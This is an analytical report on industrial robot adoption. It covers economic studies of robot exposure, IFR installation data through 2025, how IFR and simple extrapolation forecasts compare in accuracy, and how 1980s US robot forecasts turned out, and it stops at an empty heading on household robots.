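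Altindag and colleagues also show how much this kind of study depends on one industry. Car making took 81% of the new industrial robots in the United States between 2004 and 2016. Their calculation covers 19 industries but has only about as much independent variation as one covering two industries. Comparing robot use across hundreds of local areas therefore mainly means comparing areas that make vehicles with areas that don't. Their finding on disability claims held up in several tests, such as controlling for changes in local car employment. They still treat the concentration as a limitation, because the usual margins of error may be too narrow.

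The IFR's early data lack separate figures for the United States, but this gap matters less than it might seem. When Altindag and colleagues rebuilt their exposure measure with US-only data for the years after 2010, it had a correlation of 0.997 with the original.

The assumption that robots are distributed in proportion to employment is more doubtful. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses the Census Bureau's plant data to locate robots and finds that some places, which it calls robot hubs, have far more than their mix of industries would predict. A follow-up, *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2025), reports that plants with robots are larger, pay less per worker and invest more, including in computers.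 An estimate based on employment shares would miss these differences between plants in the same industry.

Company data also help explain why studies of jobs seem to contradict each other. Benmelech and Zator found that German firms hired more people after adopting robots, and that firms tended to automate when they had trouble finding workers. Yet employment grew about 0.03% a year more slowly in the industries and areas with the most robots. Both findings can be true if adopters take business from competitors that then shrink, and Altindag and colleagues cite evidence of this from France and Spain. Per robot, the German effect is similar in size to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, but the total effect is small because there are so few robots.

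The Census Bureau (2025) asked firms that had adopted AI, robotics or three other technologies how their workforce had changed between 2020 and 2022. For all five technologies, the most common answer was that the number of workers had stayed the same. This fits the evidence of small effects at adopting firms, but those firms can't know about jobs lost at their competitors.

Robots probably raised productivity in the industries that used them, though the size of the gain is still uncertain by a third or more. Their estimated effect on jobs depends on the period and on whether researchers studied firms, industries or areas. Multiplying Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot by today's robot stock would not give a reliable forecast, because the same method finds roughly zero effect or a gain in jobs for the years after 2010.

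### Can robots stand in for automation as a whole?

There is a reasonable case for using robots as a proxy for automation in general. Antón and colleagues describe industrial robots as the latest stage of factory automation, because they mostly take over the same routine physical tasks as earlier machines. Industries that buy many robots should then automate a lot overall. Benmelech and Zator found some support for this in Germany, where workplaces in industries with more robots reported being more familiar with automation and digital technology, but the link came entirely from differences within manufacturing.

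Even there, the robot count leaves out most programmed machines. In the German panel, the share of workplaces counted fell from about 15% to at most 5% when CNC machines were excluded. Among American manufacturers, 30% use specialised equipment but only 8.3% use robots. A factory that replaces ten machinists with CNC tools has automated as many jobs as one that replaces ten welders with robot arms, but the IFR's figures include only the robot arms.

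Robot exposure is a poor proxy for automation outside factories. Altindag and colleagues compared it with another common measure of automation, the share of local workers in jobs made up of routine tasks, and found a correlation of about 0.15 across American areas. Areas with many clerks and cashiers have plenty of work that software can take over but very few robots.

Robots and computers also seem to affect the economy differently. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Up to 2007, the spread of robots was associated with lower tax revenue and lower income from labour and capital. Computer and communications technology was associated with higher wages and output, and with no change in total tax revenue. The effects of robots on taxes and income faded after 2008. A study that used only robots to represent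 automation would have missed the results for computer and communications technology.

The IFR's count is therefore a fair measure of automation in the repetitive welding, handling and assembly done by large factories, above all in the car industry, but a poor measure of automation across the whole economy. Anyone studying how far AI has automated work should treat the robot count as one measure among several, alongside spending on software, machine tools and service robots. A flat robot count is weak evidence that automation has stalled, because companies spend far more on these other technologies.

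## What path have robot installations followed?

Factories installed about 80,000 industrial robots a year around 2000 and 603,000 in 2025. Most of that growth came in two bursts, from 2013 to 2018 and in 2021. The market outside China is probably no bigger now than in 2018.

### From the 1990s to 2025

Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), recalled in a 2026 speech that people once expected robots to bring the next industrial revolution. By the early 1990s, many in North America thought the robotics industry had failed, according to *美国自动化促进协会主席谈北美机器人趋势*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

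Growth over the next fifteen years was slow. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (Moniz, 2013) gives the IFR's world stock as 951,000 robots in 2006 and at least 1,035,000 in 2010. The IFR assumes a robot stays in service for twelve years, so the 2006 stock is roughly the sum of installations from 1995 to 2006, or 79,000 a year. The 2010 stock covers 1999 to 2010 and works out at 86,000 a year, only 9% more.

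The financial crisis cut installations to about 60,000 in 2009. They reached 166,000 two years later, then grew about 18% a year from 2013 to 2018, passing 400,000 in 2018. They fell by 9% in 2019 and stayed at that level in 2020. In 2021 they rose by about 140,000, the largest absolute increase on record. Asia accounted for 111,000 of that increase, according to the regional figures in Müller's *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

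Installations then levelled off at 553,000 in 2022, 541,000 in 2023 and 542,000 in 2024. Europe set a record in 2023 partly because companies finished projects that supply-chain problems had delayed. Without these delays, the 2022 peak would have been a little higher and the fall after it steeper.

Robot installations totaled 603,000 in 2025, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). In the spring, the slides for the IFR's *What's Next in Automation* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 621,000, up 15%. The final count was 18,000 lower and the growth rate four points lower, so early figures for the latest year need a wide margin of error.

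### China and everyone else

The Robot Report's *IFR World Robotics report says 4M robots are operating in factories globally* (2024) gives China's installations for 2022 and 2023, which makes it possible to subtract China from the world total for four years. All figures are in thousands of robots.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 415 | 553 | 541 | 542 | 603 |
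| China | – | 290 | 276 | 295 | 354 |
| Everyone else | 240 to 270 | 263 | 265 | 247 | 249 |
| Europe and the Americas | 131 | 141 | 148 | 135 | about 133 |
| Japan | 55 | 50 | 46 | 44 | 36 |

The 2018 figure for everyone else is an estimate. Europe, the Americas and Japan together installed about 186,000 robots that year. South Korea probably installed another 30,000 to 40,000, and the rest of Asia and unknown destinations probably accounted for 25,000 to 45,000 more. The 2025 figure for Europe and the Americas is also an estimate, based on the 11% fall in the European Union and the national figures for North America and Brazil.

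The claim that the market outside China has stopped growing is therefore right if the comparison starts in 2018. It is a little too strong if the comparison starts in 2017, when Europe and the Americas installed 113,000 robots, about 20,000 fewer than in 2025. Japan's decline since 2017 has offset up to 14,000 of that gain. The claim also leaves out a rise to about 265,000 robots outside China in 2023, followed by a drop of 18,000 in a year.

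That drop explains much of the plateau. Between 2022 and 2024, China's installations rose by 5,000 while the rest of the world's fell by 16,000. In 2025, China's rose by 59,000 and the rest of the world's by about 2,000.

Robot installations rose by a total of about 7,000 in the United States, India, Brazil and Canada, but fell by 17,000 in Japan, the European Union, South Korea and Mexico. Installations in the remaining countries must have risen by about 12,000, unless the IFR also revised its 2024 figures.

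Few large markets outside China install more robots a year than they did in 2018. Japan's installations have fallen by 34% since their 2018 peak. South Korea has installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019. US installations grew in 2025 but were still lower than in 2018 and 2022. India is the main exception. Its installations have grown by an average of 27% a year since 2020, according to the IFR, but it still installs only as many robots in a year as China does in eleven days.

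### Industries peak in different years

Installations can also change sharply in individual industries while the world total changes little. Electronics companies installed 156,920 robots in 2022 and 125,804 in 2023, a fall of 20%. The world total fell by only 2% because metal and machinery companies and a mixed group of smaller industries bought more. In 2024 the car industry installed fewer robots, and metal and machinery companies again installed more. Some of that growth may only reflect better records of which industry bought each robot.

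The growth ranking is clearer over a longer period. Müller puts average growth from 2019 to 2024 at 12% a year for metal and machinery, 8% for electronics and 5% for cars. Cars and electronics have swapped first place several times.

In 2025, three industries accounted for all of China's growth. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports the IFR's figures:

| Industry in China | Installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Extra robots |
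|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 96,400 | +16% | about 13,000 |
| Cars | 78,900 | +38% | about 22,000 |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | +44% | about 24,000 |
| Everything else | about 100,000 | about 0% | about 0 |

Installations in the smaller industries were erratic. China's food and drink companies installed 86% more robots in 2024 and 37% fewer in 2025, while textile installations fell 92% in 2025, according to Popa. Swings that large more likely reflect a few big projects, or changes in how suppliers classify their sales, than a lasting change in demand.

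Unlike those in China, car makers in the European Union and the United States installed fewer robots. The IFR's *EU´s Auto Sector Sees Sharp Drop in Robot Adoption* (2025) reports that the EU car industry installed 30,650 robots in 2024, down 5%, and that six of the ten largest car-making countries there cut back by more than a tenth. German car makers installed 25% fewer. American car makers installed 13,500 robots in 2025, 1% fewer than the year before. The IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes the overall growth in US installations to the food industry and buyers outside manufacturing.

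### What drives the swings and the trend

Car makers buy robots in large, irregular batches. A company launching a new model may refit a whole body shop with hundreds of robots, then buy few for years. The swings are clearest in small markets such as Canada, where the car industry accounted for 58% of installations in 2023. Total installations there rose 37% that year and fell 12% the next.

Orders in North America follow the same pattern. In the first quarter of 2026, car makers ordered 35.1% fewer robots than a year earlier, a drop A3 called cyclical (Business Wire, *Robot Orders Hold Steady in Q1 2026*, 2026). Total orders were flat because other industries bought more. By the third quarter, total orders were up 24.8%. According to A3 figures in O'Shei's *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (2026), orders rose 7.5% from car makers, 90.4% from car-parts suppliers, and 97.6%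 from semiconductor and electronics companies.

The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's growth to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 again puts robots at the centre of industrial policy, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The strategy has coincided with the rise of Chinese robot makers, whose share of their home market stayed around 28% for a decade, then reached 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024.

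In 2025, however, that share slipped to 55%. Foreign suppliers sold 27% more robots in China, accounting for about 34,000 of the 59,000 extra robots, while Chinese suppliers sold 15% more. Support for domestic robot makers therefore can't be the main cause of that year's rise. Policy could still have increased demand for robots by encouraging investment in car and electronics plants, but the robot figures don't distinguish that from ordinary investment.

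Falling prices have helped robot installations grow over the long run. Moniz writes that the average robot price had fallen to about a third of its 1990 level, while speed, load capacity and reliability improved. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of installations at a record $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the robots installed in 2024, their average price was about $31,000. Judging by the order totals in The Robot Report, North American companies paid about $65,000 per robot in the first half of 2026. Their average is probably higher because they buy more large arms. A different mix of robots can therefore change the average price even if the price of each model stays the same.

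Wages and labour shortages appear in almost every IFR outlook. They give companies a reason to automate, but they change too slowly to explain a 37% jump in one year or a plateau over the next three. They also don't easily explain why factories in Japan, which has one of the oldest populations in the world, now install a third fewer robots than in 2018.

The IFR assumes that fitting a robot into a production line costs about twice as much as the robot itself, so the cost of integration ought to matter more than the price of the robot. But the IFR's figures can't show whether integration costs are falling. Moniz gives 2010 sales of $5.7 billion for robots and an estimate of $17.5 billion for complete systems. The recent equivalents are $16.7 billion and $50 billion. In both cases the figure for complete systems is almost exactly three times robot sales, so it seems to reflect the IFR's assumption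 and not a measurement of integration costs.

Indirect evidence suggests that integration holds back demand. Müller says that small and medium-sized companies often lack the engineering skills to use robots, and that the system integrators who could provide those skills are "quite often the bottleneck". Sales of collaborative robots, which are meant to work near people with less safety fencing, are also growing faster than sales of other types. Their worldwide installations grew 12% in 2024, while total robot installations were flat, according to the IFR's *Press conference on World Robotics 2025* (2025). In North America, orders for collaborative robots rose 56% in the third quarter of 2026, to 1,831, or about 17% of all robots ordered.

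### Exponential, S-shaped or a series of waves?

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year. Installations rose from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, an average of 9% a year, so 9% is the natural growth rate to test.

| Year | Installed | Steady 9% growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 254 | 254 | – |
| 2016 | 297 | 277 | +7% |
| 2017 | 393 | 302 | +30% |
| 2018 | 415 | 329 | +26% |
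| 2019 | 376 | 359 | +5% |
| 2020 | 379 | 391 | −3% |
| 2021 | 519 | 427 | +22% |
| 2022 | 553 | 465 | +19% |
| 2023 | 541 | 507 | +7% |
| 2024 | 542 | 553 | −2% |
| 2025 | 603 | 603 | – |

The curve is drawn to pass through the first and last years. Between them, installations twice rose far above the curve and then stayed flat until it reached their level. The average growth rate also depends heavily on the starting year. It is 24% a year from 2009 to 2018 and about 5% from 2018 to 2025.

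An S-shaped, or logistic, curve begins like an exponential one but slows as it nears a ceiling:

growth rate = r × (1 − installations ÷ ceiling)

Here r is the growth rate when installations are tiny. In the formula, the growth rate falls in a straight line as installations rise and reaches zero at the ceiling. From 2013 to 2018, installations averaged 291,000 a year and grew about 18% annually. From 2018 to 2024, they averaged 475,000 a year and grew a little under 5% annually. A line through those two points reaches zero at about 540,000, which is a rough estimate of the ceiling.

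The estimated ceiling follows the most recent data, so it is of little use for forecasting. At the end of 2024 it matched installations almost exactly, as it had for two years, but in 2025 they rose to 603,000. Adding 2025 to the second period moves the estimate to about 580,000, which is still below that year's count.

An S-curve makes more sense for the stock than for annual installations. A factory has room for only so many robots, but it goes on replacing them after it is full. If robots last twelve years and the stock has stopped growing, installations settle at one twelfth of the stock. Comparing that level with actual installations gives a rough test of how close a market is to full:

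| Market in 2024 | Operational stock | One twelfth of the stock | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 542,464 | 45,000 | 50,077 |
| Europe | 821,384 | 68,000 | 85,006 |
| Japan | 450,530 | 38,000 | 44,453 |
| China | 2,027,190 | 169,000 | 295,045 |

Japan dropped below its replacement level in 2025, with 36,219 installations. Europe and the Americas are somewhat above theirs, and China is far above. By this test, the older markets appear to be at the top of an S-curve and China in the middle of one. The result depends on the twelve-year assumption and on robots doing the same kinds of work as they do now. Robots that could do new kinds of work would raise the limit.

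Overlapping waves best describe the record of robot installations. Car and electronics plants, China's factory expansion and its metal industry grew at different times, and the world total adds them together. But this description could fit almost any series after the fact, and forecasters can't use it to predict when the next wave will start or how large it will be.

The world total can't settle the question because different combinations of waves can add up to the same number. Three flat years could mean that every market was full, or that growth in some countries and industries offset declines in others, as happened from 2022 to 2024. The total also counts robots that replace worn-out ones together with robots that take on new work. The IFR has said in each of its last three editions that it sees no sign of the long-term growth trend ending. It was right about 2025, but it said the same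 in flat years and good ones, so the statement adds little evidence.

### Is recent AI visible in the data?

The IFR's installation figures show no clear effect of recent AI so far. Factories everywhere can buy much the same robots, so software that made robots much more useful should raise demand in many countries at once, especially in industries that have few of them. But in 2025 nearly all the growth was in China, and within China it was in the three industries that already buy the most robots.

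The growth in the United States fits the AI explanation better because it came from outside car making. But it was only about 4,300 robots, and lower integration costs or a shortage of workers would have produced the same pattern. Humanoids are also too few to matter, as the full-size humanoids in the IFR's count would add only about 1% to industrial installations.

AI affects robot demand more visibly by giving companies a reason to build factories, since making chips and other hardware for AI requires robots. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) reports in *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026) that its members' orders rose 46.6% by value in the third quarter of 2026, to a quarterly record, and it names AI-related investment among the reasons to expect further growth. JARA's figures on shipments by use, in *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績【会員ベース】*, also support this. Shipments of robots for semiconductor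 plants rose 21%, while shipments for welding, the car industry's main use of robots, rose 2.5%.

JARA's totals include circuit-board assembly machines, which the IFR leaves out. These machines made up about an eighth of the units that Japanese companies exported that quarter but nearly half of the value, so the IFR's figures for 2026 will show less of this boom. The robots the IFR does count may be ordinary arms that follow fixed paths and make AI chips.

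China's industrial robot output also suggests a strong 2026. It rose 29.1% in the first nine months of the year, according to official figures reported in Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026). Those figures include exports and machines the IFR would not count, and they don't distinguish robots bought for their AI from those bought to equip another car plant.

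## How close did the IFR's forecasts and simple extrapolations come?

Since 2013, the IFR's forecasts for the current year have missed by 7% on average, and its forecasts for three years later have missed by 18%. Both were more accurate than repeating the latest figure or extending the recent growth rate. But for three years later, averaging the results of those two simple methods is about as accurate as the IFR's forecast.

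### How the IFR makes its forecasts

The IFR's autumn report on industrial robots also forecasts the current year and gives an outlook for the next three. Müller describes the method in one sentence, as combining an assessment of economic factors, technological progress, and the opinions of some leading robot makers, major users and national associations. He gives no formula, weights or margin of error. According to *Robots Grow in Numbers*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the figures come from projections by the IFR's members, the big robot makers.

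Robot makers know a lot about the next few months because they can see their own orders. Müller based his 2025 outlook partly on first-quarter orders, which were rising in Asia and North America but already falling in Europe. The IFR also publishes in September or October, when most of the year is over, so its current-year forecast is partly an estimate of what has already happened.

Orders are much less useful for predicting demand three years later. The IFR's longer forecasts depend on people who sell to the same car and electronics companies, and who probably become optimistic or pessimistic at the same time. They also benefit from optimism, since a growing market impresses customers and investors. But they have a reason to be accurate too, because a company that believes its own inflated forecast will build too many factories.

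Over nine editions, five of the IFR's three-year forecasts were too high and four too low, and the errors cancel out almost exactly. If self-interest dominated, the forecasts would nearly always be too high. The upward bias may have grown, because five of the six forecasts since 2016 were too high. The IFR is also reluctant to predict a fall. It forecast no change for 2019 and 7% growth for 2023, but the world total fell in both years.

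The IFR has been too optimistic about technology at least once. Its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016) predicted a breakthrough in human-robot collaboration by 2019, but collaborative robots made up 4.8% of installations that year, according to ProcessOnline's *World robot utilisation up 12%* (2020).

### Two simple rules for comparison

A forecast is only useful if it is more accurate than a simple extrapolation. One extrapolation used here repeats the last full year's total, and the other continues the average growth of the last four years.

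The growth rule can go badly wrong. Installations rose from 221,000 in 2014 to 423,000 in 2018:

- 423 ÷ 221 = 1.914, and the fourth root of 1.914 is 1.176, so growth averaged 17.6% a year.
- Seven more years at that rate multiply the total by 1.176⁷, or about 3.1.
- 423,000 × 3.1 is about 1.3 million robots in 2025.

Extending the 2014 to 2018 growth rate to 2025 gives more than twice the 603,000 robots that factories installed that year. The same rule applied two years later uses the 2016 to 2020 growth rate of only 6.7% a year and gives about 545,000, which is 10% too low.

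In the tables below, both rules use the latest total known when the IFR published each edition. For the 2015 edition, this is the first count for 2014, about 229,000, which the IFR later lowered to 221,000. The outcomes are the IFR's most recent world totals, which are up to 15,000 higher than the sum of the regions because they include robots with no known destination. Outcomes through 2015 come from IFR (2016), those for 2016 to 2020 from IFR's *World Robotics 2022* (2022), and those for later years from later editions.

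### Forecasts for the current year

All robot numbers are in thousands. An asterisk marks a forecast worked out from published growth rates.

| Edition | IFR forecast | Outcome | IFR error | Error if last value repeated | Error if growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 162 | 178 | −9% | −11% | −3% |
| 2014 | 200 | 221 | −9% | −19% | +6% |
| 2015 | 265* | 254 | +4% | −10% | +6% |
| 2016 | 290 | 304 | −5% | −17% | −7% |
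| 2017 | 345* | 400 | −14% | −27% | −15% |
| 2018 | 425* | 423 | 0% | −10% | +9% |
| 2019 | 421 | 391 | +8% | +8% | +27% |
| 2020 | none | 394 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 435 | 526 | −17% | −27% | −23% |
| 2022 | 570 | 553 | +3% | −6% | 0% |
| 2023 | 590 | 541 | +9% | +2% | +9% |
| 2024 | 541 | 542 | 0% | 0% | +8% |
| 2025 | 575 | 603 | −5% | −10% | −3% |

The 2015 estimate of about 265,000 robots works back from about 400,000 in 2018 at the 15% annual growth reported in Tobe's *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018* (2015). For 2017, Robotics and Automation News' *IFR’s projected growth of collaborative robots market ‘in line’ with Universal expectations* gives growth of 18%, followed by about 15% a year. The 2016 total was about 293,000, since IFR (2017) put Japan's output of 152,600 robots at 52% of world supply. The 2018 estimate works back from 630,000 in 2021 at the 14% annual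 growth in IFR's *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018).

The IFR did better than the growth rule mainly when growth stopped. It expected no growth in 2019 and 2024, presumably because its members could see orders weakening, while the growth rule predicted further increases. Without 2019, the IFR's average error is 7% and the growth rule's is 8%.

The IFR's forecasts were furthest off when demand surged. In IFR (2021), its president expected installations to grow 13% that year, but they grew 31% by the first count.

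The near-perfect forecast for 2024 was partly luck, because its errors cancelled out. In *World Robotics 2024 Industrial Robots*, Müller (2024) expected 276,000 installations in China, which was below the actual 295,045, and slightly too few in Europe. But he expected more than 50,000 in North America, where factories installed 43,545, and his forecast was too high for smaller markets and robots with no known destination.

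### Forecasts for three years later

These forecasts extend three years past the edition's date and four years past its last full year of data. The growth rule therefore multiplies the last total by its growth factor over the previous four years.

| Edition | Year forecast | IFR forecast | Outcome | IFR error | Error if last value repeated | Error if growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
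| 2013 | 2016 | 192 | 304 | −37% | −48% | −26% |
| 2014 | 2017 | 280* | 400 | −30% | −55% | +32% |
| 2015 | 2018 | 400 | 423 | −5% | −46% | +3% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414 | 391 | +6% | −35% | −1% |
| 2017 | 2020 | 525* | 394 | +33% | −26% | +37% |
| 2018 | 2021 | 630 | 526 | +20% | −28% | +55% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584 | 553 | +6% | −24% | +46% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 500 | 542 | −8% | −29% | −11% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690 | 603 | +14% | −14% | +11% |

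The 2014 entry applies the 12% yearly growth that ASME reported to ASME's figure of 200,000. The 630,000 comes from the IFR's *Global industrial robot sales doubled over the past five years*. In it, the IFR's president, Junji Tsuda, said that machine vision, skill learning and AI that predicts failures were among the advances that would spread robots further. In 2021, the IFR forecast that the industry would reach the 500,000 milestone in 2024, but the industry passed it before the end of 2021.

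Some forecasts that came close for one year were far off for earlier years. The 2016 edition was only 6% off for 2019, but its forecasts of 322,000 for 2017 and 363,000 for 2018 were 20% and 14% too low. The market rose far above the IFR's forecasts in those two years, then fell back close to the forecast in 2019.

Forecasts of totals over several years are more accurate for the same reason. The 2017 edition forecast more than 1.7 million new robots between 2017 and 2020, and factories installed about 1.6 million. Its forecast of the working stock in 2020 was even closer, at 3,053,000 robots compared with a first count of about 3 million, even though its forecast of that year's installations was a third too high.

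Forecasts for individual countries are much less accurate than those for the world total. The 2016 edition's forecasts for 2019 differed from the first counts by an average of about 30% across China, Japan, South Korea, North America, Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Brazil, compared with 11% for the world total. South Korea installed about 33,000 robots, against a forecast of 46,000, and Brazil installed about half the 3,500 forecast. France installed 6,700, against a forecast of 4,500. The counts come mainly from the IFR releases collected in Robots-Blog's *World Robotics Report* (2022).

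This table sums up both horizons. A near miss still counts as too high or too low.

| Method | Current year: average error | Too high / too low | Three years later: average error | Too high / too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7% | 5 / 7 | 18% | 5 / 4 |
| Repeat the last value | 12% | 2 / 10 | 34% | 0 / 9 |
| Continue recent growth | 10% | 6 / 6 | 25% | 6 / 3 |
| Average of the two rules | 9% | 3 / 9 | 16% | 3 / 6 |

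At three years, the average of the two rules beats the IFR by two percentage points. With nine overlapping forecasts, that gap is too small to mean much, and choosing the average after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. Still, the result suggests that the IFR's experts add little information about demand that far ahead. Their forecasts resemble a cautious extrapolation in which growth continues, but more slowly than it has recently.

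### Why forecasts follow the last boom or slump

The IFR's assumed growth rates show where the errors come from. The middle column gives the average yearly growth the IFR expected over the three years after each edition's date, and the last column gives the actual growth.

| Edition | Growth in the last full year | Growth the IFR expected | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | −4% | 6% | 20% |
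| 2014 | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| 2015 | 29% | 15% | 19% |
| 2016 | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| 2017 | 16% | 15% | 0% |
| 2018 | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| 2019 | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 2022 | 31% | 7% | 3% |

The IFR expected 6% growth after the dip of 2012, raised its forecast to 15% as the market sped up, and kept it at 12% to 15% until after the market had stalled. IFR's *Executive Summary* (2013) called its forecast "rather optimistic", but it turned out to be the most pessimistic of the nine. Across these editions, the correlation between growth in the last full year and the forecast error three years later is about 0.6. The tendency is clear, but nine cases are too few to establish it firmly, and the 2014 edition is an exception because its forecast followed a good year and was still 30% too low.

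The 2021 edition's forecast for 2024 was only 8% too low because two errors partly offset each other. Its starting figure for 2021 was 17% too low, but it forecast too much growth after that.

The slump of 2020 made the IFR more cautious than usual, and that year's edition gave no world forecast. Milton Guerry, then the IFR's president, expected a recovery in 2021 but thought it might take until 2022 or 2023 to return to the pre-crisis level. Installations in 2021 exceeded the 2018 record by 22% on the first count.

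The IFR's written warnings have sometimes been more accurate than its numerical forecasts. Müller (2022), in *World Robotics 2022 Industrial Robots*, wrote that a minor contraction might come in 2023 as the recovery faded, and installations did fall that year. But he forecast 600,000 installations for 2023, and the slides for that edition gave 614,000, 13% more than the outcome. A year later the IFR still forecast growth for 2023, to more than 590,000 installations, according to ProcessOnline's *World Robotics report 2023* (2023). IFR's *World Robotics 2023 Report* (2023) expected installations to reach 600,000 in 2024, but they did not pass that level until 2025.

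China caused most of the recent surprises in which installations exceeded forecasts. In 2021 the IFR expected Asia to install a little over 300,000 robots, but Asia installed 381,000, with China's installations up 51%. In 2025 Müller thought China's installations could grow by around 10%, to about 325,000 robots. China installed 354,000, and the difference of 29,000 is slightly more than the error in the IFR's global forecast.

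The 2022 edition's forecast for 2025 was 87,000 robots too high, and China accounts for little of the error. Müller expected high single-digit growth in China and Japan. At 8% a year, China would have installed about 365,000 robots in 2025, only 11,000 more than it did. Japan would have installed about 64,000, but it installed 36,219. Lately the IFR has tended to underestimate China and overestimate the older markets, though it also underestimated the United States in 2025.

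### Revisions change the scores

The IFR also revises its counts of actual installations. It first counted 381,000 for 2017 and later raised that to 400,000. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) put China's 2017 installations at 156,176, up from a first count of 138,000, so China accounts for nearly all of the revision. The count for 2019 rose from 373,000 to 391,000, and the count for 2021 rose from 517,000 to 526,000. The figures for 2022 and 2023 have barely changed.

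Revisions to the counts can change how accurate a single forecast looks. The 2019 edition's forecast for 2019 was 13% too high against the first count but 8% too high against the revised one. The 2017 edition's forecast for 2017 was 9% too low against the first count and is now 14% too low. The IFR's average errors are about the same with either set of counts.

Changes in coverage matter more for the oldest forecasts. When the IFR made its 2013 forecast, its figures for China excluded robots made by Chinese manufacturers. By 2016 the figures included them, and they accounted for 31% of China's 87,000 installations, or about 27,000 robots. That is roughly a quarter of the forecast's error of 112,000. Without those robots, the forecast would still have been about 31% too low.

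### The open forecasts

IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029.

If the error for 2026 is the usual size, installations will be between about 610,000 and 705,000. The forecast is 52,000 robots above the 2025 total, and 15% growth in China would be enough to reach it if installations elsewhere stayed flat. That growth is plausible because official Chinese robot output rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026, and in 2024 installations grew half as fast as output. North American orders were also rising strongly by the third quarter. The forecast therefore looks more likely to be too low than too high, unless Japan and Europe have another bad year.

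The IFR's forecast for 2029 looks more likely to be too high than too low. It requires growth of 7.5% a year from 2025, which is below the 9% average of the past ten years but above the 5% since 2018. It is also 17% above the 691,000 that the growth rule gives, and in the nine earlier editions the IFR was never more than 7% above that rule. This comparison is a little unfair to the IFR, because the rule measures growth from 2021, a boom year. But the IFR has raised its expectations after a good year, as it has before. In 2025 it expected installations to pass 700,000 by 2028, and its new forecast implies about 750,000 for that year. An error of the usual size would put installations in 2029 between about 680,000 and 980,000.

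The IFR will probably publish its first full count for 2026 in autumn 2027 and the one for 2029 in autumn 2030. Forecasts of either number should specify that they will be scored against the first published count, because a later revision could easily change the number by more than the difference between two good forecasts.

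## How did longer-range predictions about robots turn out?

Five- to ten-year forecasts have often been wrong by a factor of two or three, far more than the IFR's three-year forecasts. The famous ones were mostly too high. But forecasters also badly underestimated China, and in 2026 banks underestimated how many humanoid robots Chinese companies would ship.

### American robots in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, American magazines announced a robot revolution, and two authors predicted that the country would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, thought such numbers made no sense because even the most optimistic people in the industry expected only 150,000 robots, or one for every ten technicians.

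The Hunts, who worked at the W. E. Upjohn Institute in Michigan, built their own forecast from the bottom up. They estimated how many robots would be welding, painting, assembling, loading machines or doing other work in 1990, first in car making and then in the rest of manufacturing. Their low case assumed slow economic growth and high interest rates, and their high case a return to post-war growth rates. Neither assumed a technical breakthrough. They arrived at 50,000 to 100,000 robots, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982, which required growth of 30% to 40% a year. They also collected other forecasts:

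| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | about 95,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 |
| Panel of industry experts, mostly robot users | 150,000 |
| Joseph Engelberger, head of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 |

The United States had 37,000 robots in September 1991 (Associated Press, *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). That was a quarter below the lowest forecast, and growth since 1982 had averaged just over 20% a year. The trade association's estimate reached 53,000 around the end of 1994 (WardsAuto), about four years later than in the Hunts' low case. It reached 158,000 around 2005 (*Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*, Assembly), about fifteen years later than Engelberger expected.

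The Hunts' predictions were too optimistic, even though they allowed for the cost of integration and other obstacles to adoption. They cited estimates that the robot made up 44% of the $125,000 cost of a single machine-loading installation, and 34% of the $2.5 million cost of a welding line with twelve robots. They also warned that engineers were scarce, that companies wanted their money back within two or three years, and that small firms would stay away.

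Longer-range predictions overestimated demand for robots, which depended heavily on General Motors. The company had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. More than a third of those were to be assembly robots, which in 1983 existed only in laboratories and pilot projects. Tech Monitor reported in 1987 that GM accounted for about 40% of the American market when it began to rethink its plans. Robot sales had already fallen from 6,748 in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986.

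The U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* later attributed weak American demand to overcomplicated machines, unrealistic hopes for productivity, old plants unsuited to robots, and plentiful workers who cost less than a robot. Japan, where labour was scarcer, had 176,000 robots in 1991. Its count included simpler machines, but the gap with the United States is too large for that to explain all of it. Factories in both countries could buy similar robots, so technology alone can't explain why American demand was so much weaker.

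### Household robots

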